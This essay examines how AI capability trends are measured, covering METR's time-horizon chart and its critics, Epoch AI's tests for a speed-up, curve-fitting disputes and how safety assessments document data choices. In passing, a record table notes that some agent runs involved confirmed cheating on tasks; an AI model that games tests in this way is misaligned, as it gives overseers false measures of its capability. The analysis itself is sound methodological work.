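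METR's original paper gives an example of how estimates of human completion times can affect the trend. When the researchers repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, they again found exponential growth, but with a shorter doubling time. They attributed the difference to that benchmark's time estimates, which seemed too low, especially for the easier tasks. This made older models' horizons look too short and exaggerated the growth.

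Tasks can also change after people have attempted them. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that some depend on websites, which may have become easier or harder to use by the time a new model is tested. If such tasks mostly get harder, the chart will understate recent progress. METR could detect this by having people repeat a few of the old tasks.

Another objection is that METR requires 50% success at every task length, although people also fail long tasks more often than short ones. The standard therefore gets harder relative to human performance as tasks get longer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's trends probably understate progress for this reason, and compares models with human success rates instead. The paper accepts that better human data are needed, and its horizons are very sensitive to those data. The objection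 is a reason to be careful with the phrase "human level", but it doesn't mean METR has measured its 50% trend incorrectly.

### Unrealistic tasks

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks behind the chart are a narrow set of software problems and differ from real work. He objects to the popular reading of the chart as evidence that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

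METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions to be fair to both people and AI agents, but most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a codebase. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, since most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks.

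These replies answer a claim about the level of the trend line. For its slope, METR relies on evidence from other fields, where it found similar exponential growth at very different levels. The evidence has limits. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which can't determine both h and β, so METR assumed that β was the same as on its own tasks. It also left out of its main analysis any benchmark where human time predicted success too weakly, meaning that for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

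Leaving those benchmarks out makes sense, because a time horizon means little when task length barely affects success. But the finding then covers only fields where time horizons work reasonably well. Nguyen and Fithian give video understanding as an example of a field where they did not. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes humans only weakly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

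Witkin also rejected the other fields as independent support, arguing in a comment published by Transformer that many of their human times are guesses, that their tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies aggressively train models for all of these benchmarks. These are good reasons not to count each benchmark as a separate confirmation, but weaker reasons to think the slope is wrong. Errors in the guessed human times change the slope only if they differ between short and long tasks. Training for benchmarks could steepen all the trends at once, but only if its effect grew from one generation of models to the next.

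The November update partly addresses the criticism by including tasks that require judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised by the result. These tasks can reveal weaknesses that the older suite missed, but measuring a trend on them will require results from several generations of models.

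Naam reports a large gap in level between benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies. Naam also raises the most direct challenge to the slope, reporting that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If the slower growth continued, messy work would fall further behind clean tasks, and no constant correction factor could convert one into the other. Four months at a single company is too little to establish that, and a longer internal series on unchanged tasks would be much better evidence.

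### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objected to how few long tasks METR used. In the comments, one reader argued that there was too little data because the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Another replied that the logistic curve is only one of many reasonable choices and that other choices also produce exponential growth.

Both are right, one about individual models and the other about the trend. The interval for one model spans 3.5 doublings, so it is little help in judging whether that model is ahead of a close rival. A trend across many models and several years can still be fairly precise, as with METR's interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time.

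Version 1.1 made the level less uncertain, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But by May 2026, new models had reached the end of the longer suite as well, and METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the work of designing the tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in early 2026 that colleagues might struggle to make similar software tasks that would stay hard enough for AI agents through the end of the year. Cotra noted that agents had already built imperfect versions of software that would take a person weeks or months to build, such as a web browser and a C compiler.

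Using expert estimates is much cheaper than timing people and lets METR add more tasks, which reduces the influence of any one of them. But it adds uncertainty to the long tasks, which determine the newest horizons. Timing people on a random sample of the long tasks would be a reasonable compromise. It would show whether the estimates are too high on average, and METR could then correct the others without paying people to complete every task.

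## Do the data show that progress sped up?

Two groups of researchers reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether AI progress had sped up. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had probably peaked in June 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. Both groups accepted METR's measurements but disagreed about how to analyze the record.

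### Many answers from one dataset

Multiverse analysis shows how much a result depends on such choices. *Increasing transparency* (Steegen and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for psychology. Researchers list every reasonable option at each step of preparing the data, run the analysis on every combination and report all the results.

Steegen and colleagues tried this on a 2013 paper about whether fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. They found five arbitrary choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. After they removed inconsistent combinations of these choices, 120 were left for the paper's first study. The published analysis had found a statistically significant effect (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave one, about the 5% expected from chance alone. In the second, larger study, 88 of 210 combinations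 gave a significant result.

The method can also show which choice matters most. In this case, the results depended heavily on whether researchers counted women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the 120 combinations to 40.

A multiverse analysis still requires someone to decide which options are reasonable, and some reasonable options may be better than others. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that researchers can add or omit options selectively and suggests collecting options from many people.

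Another approach is to give the same data to many teams. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. Slightly more than half found no significant effect, about a quarter found a negative one and 17% found a positive one. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in total:

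- 54 rejected the hypothesis (61%)
- 23 supported it (26%)
- 12 said the data could not test it (13%)

The organizers recorded 107 common decisions and team characteristics, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs about immigration accounted for the spread. A list of the obvious choices can therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

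Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because the data included at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had imitated a common situation in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem to suit it. Engzell's point also applies to AI, because "progress sped up" can mean several different hypotheses unless someone specifies the measure, the period and the scale.

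### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up

Epoch AI's April study comes close to a multiverse analysis. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on version 1.1 of the tasks
- a mathematics index, built from answers to individual questions on several tests, including FrontierMath and competition problems
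- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, Epoch AI selected data points in four ways. The first used only record-setting releases, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth used daily values from straight lines drawn between each record and the next.

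Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each of the 16 resulting datasets, or 128 fits in all. In the table, y is the capability score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | can jump and change once |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break between them | can change once |
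| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite on a set date |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error on later models. It then repeated the test, adding one data point at a time and refitting the curves, until the data ran out. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI also checked whether removing any single observation, or any tenth of the daily values, would change which curve performed best.

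The reasoning split predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best, and there was no sign of a speed-up. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of selecting data points.

Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate because several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure. The three positive results aren't fully independent, since FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index. The study also used FrontierMath's faulty first version, though that probably did little harm to the mathematics index. A question that no model answers correctly gets a very high difficulty and barely affects the comparison between models.

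Testing on later data protects against curves that fit noise. It protects less against hindsight, because nobody in June 2024 would have known to divide models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones. But the split matches a real change in how developers built models, so it is more credible than a date chosen only because the trend line bends there.

### The starting date

The study compared recent progress with a trend that begins around 2023, at the start of a slow period. GPT-4 came out in March of that year, and no model clearly surpassed it on the ECI for about a year.

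Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis, includes older models. Its data give these rates between selected record-setting models:

| Period | ECI points per year | Doubling time of METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (March 2022 to March 2023) | 7.2 | 3.8 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 3.3 | 8.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the top model of November 2025 | 17.0 | 4.3 months |

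Both measures grew much faster after mid-2024 than in the previous 15 months. Compared with the year before GPT-4, the ECI still grew much faster, but the time horizon did not. Starting that pre-GPT-4 period just three months earlier, with Google's GLaM in December 2021, raises its ECI rate from 7.2 to 13.4 points a year.

These early figures are weak evidence on their own. GLaM's score has a 90% interval from 89 to 116, and GPT-3.5's time horizon was only about 36 seconds. An average over a longer period is more reliable. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4, and the pace since mid-2024 has been faster than that too.

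Using data from December 2021 onward, Epoch AI found that the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before a break in April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterward. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. In an update that uses data from September 2026 and starts with GPT-4, Epoch AI's figures are 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Both analyses find that the pace roughly doubled, though they define the slow period differently.

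### What counts as a reasoning model

The two analyses also disagree about when the pace changed. The 90% interval for the earlier break ends in August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September.

Part of the explanation is probably that the earlier analysis required its two trend lines to meet. If capability jumps, such lines can fit the jump only by starting to rise before it. The update allows a jump, and its two lines are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out, which is about nine months of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models.

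The definition of a reasoning model is another complication. In the update, Epoch AI classified every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. This rule is practical, but it puts later models such as GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, in the reasoning group. These misclassifications have little effect on the trend, because only record-setting models determine it.

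The rule for earlier models matters more. The figure of 6 points a year combines a slow period with a fast one. The best non-reasoning score rose 3.8 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3 points a year. It then rose 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5, or 11 points a year. Progress in non-reasoning models therefore seems to have sped up in 2024 as well, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points.

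This is stronger evidence that progress sped up in 2024 than that reasoning was the only cause. Epoch AI acknowledges that its label covers several changes that arrived within a few months. Developers used more computing time per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and made models write out their reasoning.

### Scale and subject matter

Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so steady exponential growth counted as a constant rate of progress, and only a shorter doubling time counted as a speed-up.

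Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, which complicates this. Most of the leading models from GPT-4 until late 2024 had horizons in that range. Corrected horizons would probably have grown faster during that period, making the later speed-up in minutes look smaller. A speed-up in estimated ability should be less affected, because those estimates closely match the logarithm of METR's published horizons. The ECI has a similar problem, because its points may not be equal units of capability.

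The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which limits how far the finding applies. Epoch AI warns that AI may not have improved as quickly at tasks whose answers are harder to check.

WeirdML is also a coding test, so it can't settle that question. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on such tight limits. If so, the exception suggests progress can vary within coding, but it is weak evidence about progress in law, teaching or management.

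The WeirdML result could also reflect a lack of data. The index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the earlier slope is hard to estimate. If records came every four months and each score had the same amount of random error, a second year of earlier scores would cut the uncertainty in that slope by more than half. Failing to detect a change is therefore only modest evidence that progress on WeirdML stayed steady.

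### When releases become more frequent

Developers can make progress look faster simply by releasing models more often. Suppose that their best internal model improves steadily by 10 points a year. They release it once a year for two years, then every three months:

| Year | Releases | Average of the best public score | Average with interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
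| 3 | 4 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 33.75 | 35 |

The average public score rises by 10 points, then 13.75, then 10. The temporary speed-up appears because the public waits less time for each improvement. Interpolation draws a straight line between releases, so the average rises by 10 points every year. This describes the development of the technology better, but it includes capability that the public did not yet have.

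Releases did become more frequent. Five models set ECI records in the 18 months from GPT-4 until just before the first reasoning models, and 13 did in the next 21 months. More frequent releases also give busy periods more weight in a fitted line. Epoch AI corrected for this by using daily values when it measured prediction errors, and still found a speed-up.

More releases also mean more chances to set a record by luck, and interpolation does not remove this effect. Using every main numbered release, including those that set no record, largely avoids the problem. The conclusion also held for that set of releases, which is good evidence that release schedules don't fully explain the speed-up.

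### Records set after the study

The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. On September 1, 2026, the highest ECI score in Epoch AI's data was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June. By then, the reasoning trend line was at about 165, so progress appeared to be slowing.

Two releases soon reversed that impression. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 that month, three to four points above the trend. In November, Stewart and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The September trend implied about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174.

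Fable 5.2 was therefore at the upper edge of the range consistent with the existing trend. Epoch AI also changed its method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. It would take several more records well above the trend to show that progress had sped up again.

### Several curves, one past

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to 15 leading models' horizons in plain minutes. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

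The comparison favors the S-curve because it measures error in squared minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error counts equally for every model on the logarithmic scale, but in squared minutes a 10% error for GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much as one for GPT-4, so the newest few models largely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the curves were fitted to different targets and that their analysis was not a rigorous forecast.

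Their S-curve soon failed as a prediction. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point, and they placed that point in June 2025. The best horizons around then were 91 minutes in April and 110 minutes in July, so the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in their data, had a horizon of 289 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this case to argue that growth may eventually level off, but not necessarily when someone happens to analyze it.

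Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for reasoning. The first curve reached its turning point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that reasoning drove much of the recent progress, but they think this gain could run out unless developers find another breakthrough.

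*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues more broadly that the record can't settle such disputes. Moss fitted four curves to METR's newer data, one with steady growth in ability, two with accelerating growth, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Steady growth would produce a one-month horizon around September 2028, while the quadratic curve, one of the two that accelerate, would do so in November 2027. The curve that levels off would almost never reach a one-month horizon.

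A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these shapes would fit the earlier years badly. When Moss added the older models, the differences in fit became even smaller, but the trend had a visible bend that a single smooth curve did not match well. Moss had not tested a curve with a break, so this result is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that the pace changed once in 2024.

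The data also don't give a useful estimate of when horizons would become infinite. Moss tried a curve that includes such a date, and the estimated date stayed where the initial assumptions had put it. METR sees a good theoretical argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, because an AI as general as a person should have no limit on task length. But METR says there is little data on how much faster growth would become.

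The uncertainty is easy to see with the 11 record-setting time horizons on METR's original tasks from June 2024 to November 2025. Suppose that

log₂(horizon) = a + bt + ct²

where t is time in years. If c is zero, the doubling time is constant. If c is 0.4, the number of doublings per year rises by 0.8 every year, and if c is −0.4, it falls by the same amount. Choosing the best a and b for each value of c gives:

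| Curve | Typical error on past models | Horizon in November 2025 | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| slowing (c = −0.4) | 17% | 3.4 hours | 11 hours |
| steady (c = 0) | 16% | 3.7 hours | 22 hours |
| accelerating (c = 0.4) | 17% | 3.9 hours | 46 hours |

The curves fit the past data almost equally well, but when they are extended by another year, the highest horizon is four times the lowest. METR's later measurements don't show which curve fits better, because the 27 hours it reported in November 2026 came from a different set of tasks.

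Adding just two older models, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, raises the steady curve's typical error to 26%, while an accelerating curve with c close to 0.4 has an error of 16%. The evidence for a speed-up therefore comes mainly from the contrast between 2023 and later years. The data from mid-2024 to late 2025 show fast growth but don't show it getting faster.

### Which statements hold up best

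Some statements about past progress depend much more on the analyst's choices than others. From most to least secure, they are:

1. **Direction.** Leading models became much more capable between 2023 and 2026. Every measure here agrees, including WeirdML.
2. **Order of models.** Models a generation apart usually keep their order when the method changes, but close rivals may not. On the revised ECI, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% for Claude Opus 5.5.
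3. **Rate.** A growth rate is meaningful only with its measure and period attached. METR's doubling times, for example, depend heavily on the starting date.
4. **A change in rate.** Progress in coding and mathematics was very probably faster after mid-2024 than in the year after GPT-4. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and its extent in other fields is largely unknown.
5. **Shape of the curve.** The data can rule out some specific curves, such as an S-curve with a ceiling near 200 minutes. They can't show whether growth since mid-2024 has been exactly exponential, slightly faster or slightly slower.

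## How can scientific assessments document these choices?

Policymakers mostly see these trends in scientific assessments, which summarize other people's research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, is a yearly collection of statistics about the field. Both reports discuss the weaknesses of AI tests at some length, but mostly apart from the charts.

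### What the charts include

The table covers three charts from the first report and two from the second, along with the information in their captions, footnotes and accompanying text.

| Chart | Which models | Which tests | Damaged scores | Data version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report: benchmark scores, April 2023 to November 2025 | "leading" systems, no rule | four "key" benchmarks, with the subject of each | general warning about contamination in the text | Epoch AI, 2025 |
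| Safety Report: training compute, 2012 to 2025 | "leading" models, no rule | none needed | none needed | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Safety Report: task length at 80% success | no rule | software tasks; a supplement gives their number, 170 | no rule for cheating | Kwa and colleagues, 2025 |
| AI Index: 11 benchmarks against a human baseline | best model of each year | a selection of tasks that allow structured scoring | assumes that company-reported results are accurate | AI Index, 2026 |
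| AI Index: Arena ratings | top model in each group | one leaderboard | criticism of the leaderboard, in a separate passage | exported in March 2026, with settings |

The Safety Report gives the most detail about task length. The caption states the success rate and explains that task length is the time human professionals take, and the text warns that the tasks lack the messiness of real work. But the caption cites only the paper by Kwa and colleagues, which first appeared in March 2025. The text gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which is METR's figure for GPT-5, a model released that August. So at least some of the numbers must come from a later version of the data, and readers who want to check them have to guess which one.

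The report's other figures for task length are also hard to reconcile. The 50% horizon is just over two hours in the main text but 2.5 hours in the supplement. According to the supplement, models with a 2.5-hour horizon have an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes and succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. With those two horizons, METR's formula would give a success rate of about 40%. The lower figure may be a raw success rate on the few tasks of about that length, not a value from the fitted curve. Either is legitimate, but readers need to know which one they are looking at.

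The training compute figures have a similar gap. According to the report, compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. The report projects growth by 2030 of 125-fold in the summary of one section, roughly 3,000-fold in the main text, and 10,000-fold since GPT-4 in the supplement. At fivefold a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,125-fold growth takes five, so the first two figures probably start from different dates. The third implies growth of only 3.3 to 3.9 times a year, depending on whether it runs to the end or the start of 2030. Each projection needs a starting model and a past growth rate. If the report stated both, readers could tell how much of the difference comes from the past record.

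The report does better on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. It estimates a threefold improvement each year and gives the range consistent with past data as twofold to sixfold.

The benchmark chart includes SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The report used evidence published before December 2025, so it could not have covered the flaws that OpenAI and Epoch AI described in 2026. But the chart doesn't identify the version of FrontierMath, so readers today can't tell from the report that Epoch AI has since replaced the test behind those scores.

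#### Percentages in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's chart of 11 benchmarks shows each year's best model score as a percentage of a human baseline. A footnote explains this, which is good practice, but the result is still easy to misread. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025", which sounds as if models solved nearly every problem. The best published score was about 81%. If that is close to 100% of the human baseline, the baseline must be only a little above 81%, but neither the chart nor its footnote gives the number.

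The human baseline also determines when AI seems to reach human level. If models' scores rise from 40% to 80%, they go from 50% to 100% of a baseline of 80%. With a baseline of 95%, the same scores go from 42% to 84% of the baseline, and the models still appear to be well behind people.

The Arena charts have the best source notes of the five. Each footnote gives the month when Stanford HAI exported the ratings and the setting it used, "style control", which adjusts for features such as the length and formatting of answers. But the chapter describes the gaps between models inconsistently. It puts the lead of the best closed model over the best open one at 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Both percentages describe a 49-point lead, divided by the higher rating (1,503) to get 3.3% and by the lower one (1,454) to get 3.4%.

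Neither percentage means much, because the zero point of these ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any predictions, but it would cut the lead from 3.4% to 2.0%. Expected win rates are easier to interpret. Based on the chapter's figures, the best closed model would be expected to win about 73% of its comparisons with the best open one in May 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 57% in March 2026.

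A missing definition probably caused a more serious error in one of the chapter's headline findings. Stanford HAI reports error rates on widely used benchmarks of up to 42%, the rate it gives for GSM8K. The figures come from a 2025 study by Sang Truong and colleagues, who used statistics to flag suspicious questions for experts to check. The chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. On that reading, 42% is 21 questions, or 1.6% of the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. The true error rate could be higher, since this measure ignores the other questions, but the chart doesn't support a rate of 42% for the whole test.

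#### Updates and the UN panel

The Safety Report's organizers introduced shorter Key Updates because, as Bengio and colleagues explained, one annual report can't keep pace with the field. Two followed the January 2025 edition, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), an Australian government page revised in June 2026. The first covered capabilities. The second covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Both came out before the 2026 edition, so they could not record later revisions to the data behind its charts.

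The United Nations now has a comparable body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out on July 1 and covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports the panel's finding that AI task complexity is doubling every four to seven months. The ends of this range match METR's doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2019, respectively. If the panel's figures come from METR, the range describes two different periods, but someone who sees only the range would probably take it for uncertainty about a single rate.

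The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" that doesn't commit any member to every point, and says that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's website, it plans briefs on fast-moving topics, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. A new series of reports is a good place to start recording data choices, because there are no old charts to reconstruct.

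### Practices worth copying

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked on this problem for much longer. Its 2021 report on climate science estimated that the average global temperature was 1.09°C higher in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900, with a likely range of 0.95 to 1.20°C. The baseline and the endpoint are therefore part of the claim. The estimate was an average of four datasets from different research groups, which filled gaps in the measurements differently.

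The four datasets share many of the same thermometer readings. Their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend much on how each group processed the readings, but weaker evidence that the readings were right. Agreement among capability indices built from Epoch AI's collection of scores has the same limitation.

The IPCC also distinguished further warming from the effect of changed methods when it updated its estimates. In 2013, it estimated the warming up to 2003–2012 at 0.78°C. The 2021 report attributed 0.19°C of the increase since then to further warming and about 0.1°C to better methods and data. Few AI assessments make this distinction, although a single revision of METR's tasks reduced its estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

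IPCC guidance also asks authors for a "traceable account" of how they used the evidence to reach each finding and to decide how confident to be in it. The main statements in the 2021 summary for policymakers end with the numbers of the chapter sections that support them. Skeptical readers can follow these references down to the individual studies, and policymakers can ignore them.

AI assessments could adopt stated baselines and traceable accounts immediately. Obtaining several independent datasets is harder, because few groups besides METR can afford to time people on hundreds of tasks. Independent reanalyses of METR's data are a partial substitute, since they check how the data were processed but not the tasks themselves or the measurements of how long people took.

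#### Epoch AI's changelog and reviews

Epoch AI publishes the rules that decide which models enter its database, and it keeps a changelog. By May 2026, Epoch AI had made three dated entries in it:

- In June 2024, it defined its confidence labels in terms of 90% confidence intervals for the estimated values.
- In May 2025, it "clarified" the rule for frontier models and changed a formula for the power used in training.
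- In July 2025, it extended the documentation from notable models to all the models it records.

The May 2025 changelog entry doesn't give the old or new wording of the frontier rule, or the number of models whose status changed. Such details can matter a lot, since one older definition of "frontier" gave much slower compute growth than the top-10 rule on the same data. A more useful entry would include these details and the headline growth rate before and after the change.

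In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart described as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Each reviewed benchmark gets one of three labels: "verified", "flawed" or "not enough information". The last label is valuable because it stops people from assuming that a test is sound just because nobody has found a problem with it.

An assessment could fit a trend with every benchmark, then again without the flawed ones, and report both results. It shouldn't automatically delete the flawed ones, since a faulty test can still rank models correctly, as the first version of FrontierMath seems to have done. Any label that marks a benchmark as flawed or sound also needs a date, since later evidence may change it. Epoch AI's own early estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was far too low, and a review based on it would have been wrong. Since Epoch AI runs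 FrontierMath, outside reviewers would be better placed to label that test.

#### METR's open data

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual test runs, which allowed Moss, Nguyen and Fithian, and ErnestScribbler to reanalyze its work. A list of caveats written by METR alone would not have covered everything they found.

Even with open data, outsiders can test how METR analyzed its results much more easily than they can test whether its tasks were fair. METR keeps most of the tasks private, and ErnestScribbler had to ask for more data about the people who attempted them.

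#### Recommendations for benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters*, a November 2025 paper by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the studies used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The paper makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability that the test is meant to measure.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else.
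3. Choose tasks that represent it well.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused material.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the score measures the ability.

The paper illustrates the fourth point with math problems from exams that ban calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles harder arithmetic.

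These recommendations would improve the data behind a trend, but they apply to one benchmark at a time. They don't cover which models to include, how to combine benchmarks or when to start the trend line, and these choices can change a trend even if every benchmark in it is excellent.

### A one-page record for a trend chart

An assessment could publish a short record with each trend chart. The group that produced the data could fill in most of it, and the assessment's authors could add the alternatives. Here is a record for METR's trend in models since 2023, as it stood in January 2026:

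| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success |
| Source and version | METR, version 1.1 of its task suite, January 2026; METR corrected an error in the fitting in March |
| Result | Doubles every 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) |
| Inclusion rule | Record-setting releases since 2023, among the public models METR chose to test |
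| Models excluded | METR did not re-measure 19 of its 33 earlier models, including all those from before 2023. It also never tested some public models, mainly because of limited capacity; their number is unknown |
| Tests and known defects | 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR used estimated lengths for 29% of them, and for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. About 15% have public solutions |
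| Test setup | A scaffold chosen by METR, six runs per task, limits on time and tokens |
| Suspect scores | Runs with confirmed cheating count as failures |
| Fitted form | A logistic curve for each model, then an exponential trend |
| Result under alternatives | Starting in 2019: 196 days. Starting in 2024: 89 days. Original task suite, since 2023: 165 days |
| Choices that matter little | An 80% success rate instead of 50% gives a very similar trend. Allowing for errors in human times changes the doubling time by less than 10% |
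| Who would choose differently | Someone describing the whole history of language models would start in 2019. Someone studying reasoning models would start in 2024. Critics who doubt that the tasks resemble real work would use messier ones |

The headline result means that time horizons multiplied by about 6.9 each year. The alternatives give yearly factors of 3.6 when growth is measured from 2019, 4.6 on the original tasks, and 17 when growth is measured from 2024. Readers can see from these figures that the starting year matters more than the choice between these two task suites, and that growth was fast in every case.

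The critics' preferred alternative has no number in the record, because nobody has measured several generations of models on a large set of messy tasks. The last row should still include such objections, because a record that lists only the alternatives someone has already calculated may leave out the most important uncertainty.

Authors need a rule for choosing the alternatives, or they could pick ones that make the trend look as certain or uncertain as they like. A reasonable rule is to include only options that a named group has used or defended, and to show the ones that raise and lower the result the most. A full multiverse analysis would be better where the data allow it, but two or three well-chosen alternatives provide much of the benefit and fit on a page.

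Studies of AI prices show why it helps to fill in the first field, even if the answer may look obvious. Stewart reported an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, also at Epoch AI, that the price of getting the same performance from AI has dropped by roughly 47% every quarter for three years, or about 92% a year. Using the method chosen in advance, Zhu estimated that prices at constant capability fell 40% a year. After ten years, the price would be 0.6% of its starting value at Zhu's rate and practically zero at Roodman and Emberson's. With a precise definition of each price and a list of the models behind it, readers could work out how much of this gap is real disagreement and how much comes from measuring different things.

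### Objections to keeping records

#### Cost

Recording these choices takes work, and the people who write assessments are often volunteers with other jobs. This is less work than it sounds for a report like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose chapter on capabilities has only three charts of past trends in benchmark scores, compute or task length. The AI Index has many more, but three of the 11 highlights in its technical chapter rely on Arena ratings, so one record could cover all three, and minor charts could go without one.

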